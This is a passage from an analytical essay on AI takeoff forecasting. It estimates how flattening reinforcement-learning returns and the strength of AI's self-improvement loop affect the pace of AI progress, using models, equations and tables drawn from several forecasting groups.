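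The estimate also depends on which developers are included. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

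Forecasters have to be careful not to mistake one company's growth for an industry trend. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

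The next year should make the cause of Anthropic's faster progress clearer. If Anthropic began catching up on RL in October 2025 and closed a gap of 3 OOMs at the pace of scaling from o1 to o3, its RL would reach parity around January 2027. Anthropic's progress should then slow noticeably during 2027 unless AI assistance makes up the difference. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should hold or increase, and other developers with equally good agents should speed up too.

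For now, it seems reasonable to assume that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, somewhat less than METR's central estimate implies. If Anthropic's earlier rate of 1.1 OOMs a year included little progress from RL, AI adds 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs a year. That would offset the whole loss at parity for a developer whose pretraining had been flat, but only a quarter to two thirds of it for one whose pretraining had been growing.

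## Would a takeoff still be fast if RL returns had flattened?

A takeoff could still be fast, but it would probably need a steady supply of new compute. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, better research judgement alone was enough to make AI progress accelerate in 38% of simulations. If flattening RL returns halved the capability gained from each tenfold increase in effective compute, that share would fall to about 17%. Estimates from September 2026 suggest that AI's self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself, and the evidence from November probably doesn't change that.

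### When self-improvement accelerates

Better software lets AI do more research, and more research produces better software. But the easiest ideas go first. AI research accelerates without new hardware only if improvements raise research output faster than ideas get harder to find. A standard equation for this is:

growth rate of S = k × L^λ / S^β

S is software efficiency, L is research labour, λ sets how much extra labour helps, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the case where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so L grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

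Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion uses a returns parameter, *r*, which equals λ/β here and has nothing to do with Ord's exchange rate. It measures how many times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. AI Futures Project converts *r* into *b*, the length of each doubling of research speed relative to the one before:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last. AI 2027's takeoff forecast used values of 1.56 and 2.77 in different places, so each doubling took 78% or 64% as long as the last. The forecasters estimated *r* crudely, from their own guess at how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to an SAR.

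The AI Futures Model replaced this with an estimate based on research taste. The estimate combines how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.79. Doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

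Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from how quickly AI's research taste improves. AI Futures Project estimated that rate from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures, because nobody had a long record of AI's research taste.

Takeoff in the full model is faster than these figures suggest, because compute keeps growing and better coding helps a little. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

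### Where RL enters the loop

RL matters most through its effect on how fast taste improves. Suppose each OOM of effective compute adds half as much capability as before. A given software improvement then raises research output half as much, which halves *r*. A loop with an *r* between 1 and 2 would fade instead of accelerating, and only a loop that started above 2 would keep accelerating. An *r* of 2 corresponds to a *b* of 0.71, which is almost exactly the pace in AI 2027. In the AI Futures Model, 17% of simulations matched or exceeded that pace.

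The table shows how long research takes to become eight times as fast, with compute fixed. It assumes the first doubling in research speed takes four months if RL returns have not flattened. If they have, research starts at the same speed, but the first doubling takes two to three times as long because it requires more software progress.

| Starting value of *r* | *b* before and after halving | Time to an eightfold speed-up before and after |
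|---|---|---|
| 2.77 (AI 2027, higher value) | 0.64, then 0.82 | 8 months, then 23 months |
| 1.56 (AI 2027, lower value) | 0.78, then 1.22 | 10 months, then 3 years |
| 0.79 (AI Futures Model, median) | 1.21, then 2.9 | 15 months, then 13 years |

Halving is a severe assumption, because at Ord's exchange rate RL supplies only a quarter of the gain when a developer scales pretraining and RL together. Losing RL's whole contribution would reduce *r* by a quarter, from 1.56 to 1.17, and the loop would still accelerate. Halving is more plausible for research taste itself, if models learn it mainly by practising research.

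The same reasoning applies to Davidson's guess, in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, that AI would go from matching professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year. Software efficiency was doubling about once a year, and he expected AI to increase software research effort more than tenfold. If progress rose in proportion, software would improve by about 3 OOMs in the first year. If each OOM added half as much capability, AI would need 6 OOMs to get as far, and the later ones would be harder to find.

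RL also affects how much compute each new model needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI may improve one part of training much faster than another, which produces a "growth spurt" that stalls. Suppose a model needs 50 units of compute for pretraining and 50 for RL. If AI makes pretraining ten times as efficient and leaves RL unchanged, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Further gains in pretraining alone can't bring it below 50. This limit hardly mattered when RL took 1% of the compute.

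Compute used for RL can't be used for experiments. A one-time cut in experiments slows every doubling by the same factor but leaves *b* unchanged, so an accelerating loop would start slower but still accelerate. The loop weakens if the number of AI researchers grows while the number of experiments doesn't, because each additional researcher then contributes less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

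Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability until they outgrow the compute available for training, and then capability stagnates. RL may partly behave like this, since it achieves more on stronger base models.

### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong estimates that takeoff would be slowed by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8, if a developer had only a tenth of the compute for experiments, AI researchers and training. The estimate comes from simulations with a modified AI Futures Model. If the cut came two years before the automated coder arrived, the median slowdown was a factor of about five.

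The modification matters for RL. Most takeoff models multiply all the compute a developer has ever spent on training by today's software efficiency, as in E = C × S. A new algorithm then improves every past training run as soon as someone discovers it. In reality, a developer has to train with the new algorithm to benefit from it. The LessWrong analysis therefore applies software efficiency only to new training:

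growth of E per year = T × S

Here T is the compute the developer spends on training each year. The two approaches give very different answers when compute falls suddenly. The usual models have no natural way to represent a tenfold cut. Reducing C by 90% overstates the slowdown, because the developer's best model instantly loses an order of magnitude of capability even though the developer still has its weights. Leaving C alone understates the slowdown, because software improvements keep raising the value of old training runs and progress slows by only about half.

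With the new equation, progress drops tenfold at once and then partly recovers as software improves. The slowdown eventually settles at about:

slowdown = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

In this formula, λ is the return to compute for experiments. With illustrative values of 0.5 for λ and 1 for β, the slowdown is a factor of 5.6. That factor is 3.2 if ideas barely get harder to find, and approaches ten if they get harder very quickly. A developer slowed by a factor of six reaches each level of capability with software about 1.7 times as efficient as it would otherwise have had, which makes up for some of the missing compute.

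Flattening RL returns resemble a cut in compute that affects training but not experiments. If every training FLOP became a tenth as productive, λ would drop out of the numerator, and the slowdown would be a factor of 3.2 with β at 1. The slowdown would be smaller if only RL became less productive.

RL shows why the distinction between old and new training matters. Suppose a developer has spent 1,000 units of RL compute on a model, can add 100 a month, and finds an algorithm that is twice as efficient. Under E = C × S, the model immediately has the equivalent of 2,000 units. In practice, the algorithm improves only new training, so the developer adds the equivalent of 200 units a month and takes five months to reach 2,000. With a tenth of the monthly compute, it would take more than four years.

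When RL was cheap, this delay was negligible. DeepSeek could have repeated R1's RL stage with a better algorithm for about $1 million. At parity, repeating the RL stage costs as much as pretraining, so models that use E = C × S became less accurate as RL grew. Even the LessWrong analysis may be too optimistic about the developer with less compute, because it treats training as one continuous run. If an improvement requires a new base model, the developer has to start from scratch.

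### How short a generation can get

Training takes time as well as compute. In Forethought's analysis of intelligence explosions, the generation time is how long one pass around the feedback loop takes. The analysis shows that capability can grow towards infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, each generation may still bring a larger improvement than the last, but capability will remain finite at every date.

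Suppose AI researchers take three months to design a new model and three months to train it. If each generation halves both the design time and the training time, five generations take less than 12 months, and in theory infinitely many fit into a year. If only the design time halves, five generations take about 21 months, and each later one takes at least three months.

RL could set this minimum, since each update to the model usually depends on earlier ones. The median software engineering attempt in the Microsoft AI run took 93 minutes. If a developer waited that long for each batch of attempts, 1,000 successive updates would take 65 days, however many chips it had. Developers can overlap batches and speed up their models, so 65 days isn't a hard limit. But longer research tasks would raise the minimum, so a developer that tries to restore RL returns with longer tasks may take longer to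 produce each generation of models.

A takeoff can be fast even with a minimum generation time. Forethought finds that growth can still be faster than exponential with generations of fixed length, as long as the improvements get large enough. The equation with S^(λ−β) can't represent this case, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it reaches infinity at a finite date. Forecasters who use *r* may have good reason to expect acceleration, but they shouldn't take the infinite end point literally.

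### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the loop as a product:

loop strength = return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better software

At a strength above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute. AI doesn't have to do all the research for this to happen, and progress may fade even if AI does all of it.

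They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and their regression implies that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

The actual figure since early 2025 was probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. If they were right, each point would have added about 9%, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they think the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI, for example, reported in July that the share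 of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

Their estimate depends on the number of ECI points gained per OOM, which would fall if returns flattened. If an OOM added 7.5 points instead of 15, each point would have to raise research effort by about 31%, more than three times the estimated rate. Developers have published little about how RL scales, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so outsiders can't easily tell whether returns have begun to flatten.

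Naam was more sceptical in September 2026. He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He points out that OpenAI's models completed without help only 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and that Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in research shows no tasks that Claude completed autonomously. But AI can also speed up research by assisting people, so the loop can be stronger than this evidence suggests.

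METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic favours a stronger loop than Naam's. In one of their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI made overall progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. Software had supplied 0.48 of the 1.1 OOMs of progress a year. If all the extra progress came from software, AI made software progress 1.5 times as fast in May and 2.6 times as fast in November.

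Over those six months, Anthropic's best models may have gained 7 ECI points, at the frontier's usual pace, or 14 at twice that pace. On those figures, each point made software progress 4% to 9% faster. If progress rises only with the square root of research effort, each point raised effort by 9% to 18%. The loop strength is therefore between 0.3 and 1.1, mostly below the threshold. At the low end of METR's estimate, AI's effect hardly grew after May, and the calculation gives a strength near zero.

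### What a weaker loop can still do

A loop that can't sustain itself still amplifies growth from outside it. If staff and compute keep growing, better software adds to research effort, which improves software again by a smaller amount, and so on. In the long run, this multiplies software progress by:

1 / (1 − loop strength)

| Loop strength | Software progress multiplied by | If capability per OOM halves |
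|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Naam's upper value) | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.79 (AI Futures Model's median, after full automation) | 4.7 | 1.6 |

Flattening slows progress most when the feedback loop is just below the threshold. Halving a loop strength of 0.79 cuts the pace by almost two thirds, while halving a strength of 0.2 changes little because AI was adding little to begin with. The multiplier also applies to outside growth, which may itself be slowing. If growth in total compute falls after 2028, a takeoff that depends on it slows in proportion, however useful the AI researchers are.

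AI can also increase its own supply of compute by earning money. When Cunningham and colleagues add this to their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if the software loop and the economic loops reach a combined strength of 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.56 could therefore contribute to such an acceleration if revenue bought enough chips and data. But long construction times would make this kind of takeoff much slower than one driven by software.

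### Could AI researchers get around the problem?

AI researchers might find methods that need less compute. Lifland expects a developer with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that depends more on labour and less on experiments, a shift the AI Futures Model leaves out. Making RL training tasks is a good candidate for this kind of research. Cunningham and colleagues note that people are only beginning to learn how to build better RL environments, and that AI could help design them.

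Whether this works depends on why returns flattened. If developers ran short of varied, checkable tasks, a large AI workforce could write and test more of them, and returns might recover quickly. If each tenfold increase in RL compute simply adds less than the last, more tasks won't help much, and the workforce would have to find a better algorithm. If the missing skill is judging research whose results take months to appear, AI labour can't shorten the wait by much, although it might find quicker experiments that predict the results.

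Another possibility is that AI finds a successor to RL, a new method that starts with a tiny share of compute. It might not need huge experiments to do so, since even the earliest and smallest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart showed promise. Kokotajlo expects AI to bring advances such as learning on the job and learning from less data soon after it has greatly accelerated research.

A gain the size of o1's, equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about nine, would add about 14 ECI points. At 9% per point, research effort would grow to about three and a half times its previous level. If the loop strength stayed at 0.56, the initial gain of almost 1 OOM would eventually grow to about 2.2 OOMs in total, and then the effect would fade. One such gain would therefore produce a burst of progress, but a sustained takeoff would need several of them or a stronger loop.

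The timing of flattening also matters, because early automation and fast takeoff tend to go together in the AI Futures Model. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger taste loop than AI 2027's, compared with 17% of all simulations. On that view, flatter RL returns would delay automated research and also slow the takeoff that follows.

Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. If automation comes late, developers will have built far more compute by then, and the first AI to reach the threshold may use it very inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement. This is plausible if the missing piece was a new idea. If the first automated researchers instead reach that threshold through years of ever larger RL runs, much of that compute will already be in use, and their successors will need even more compute.
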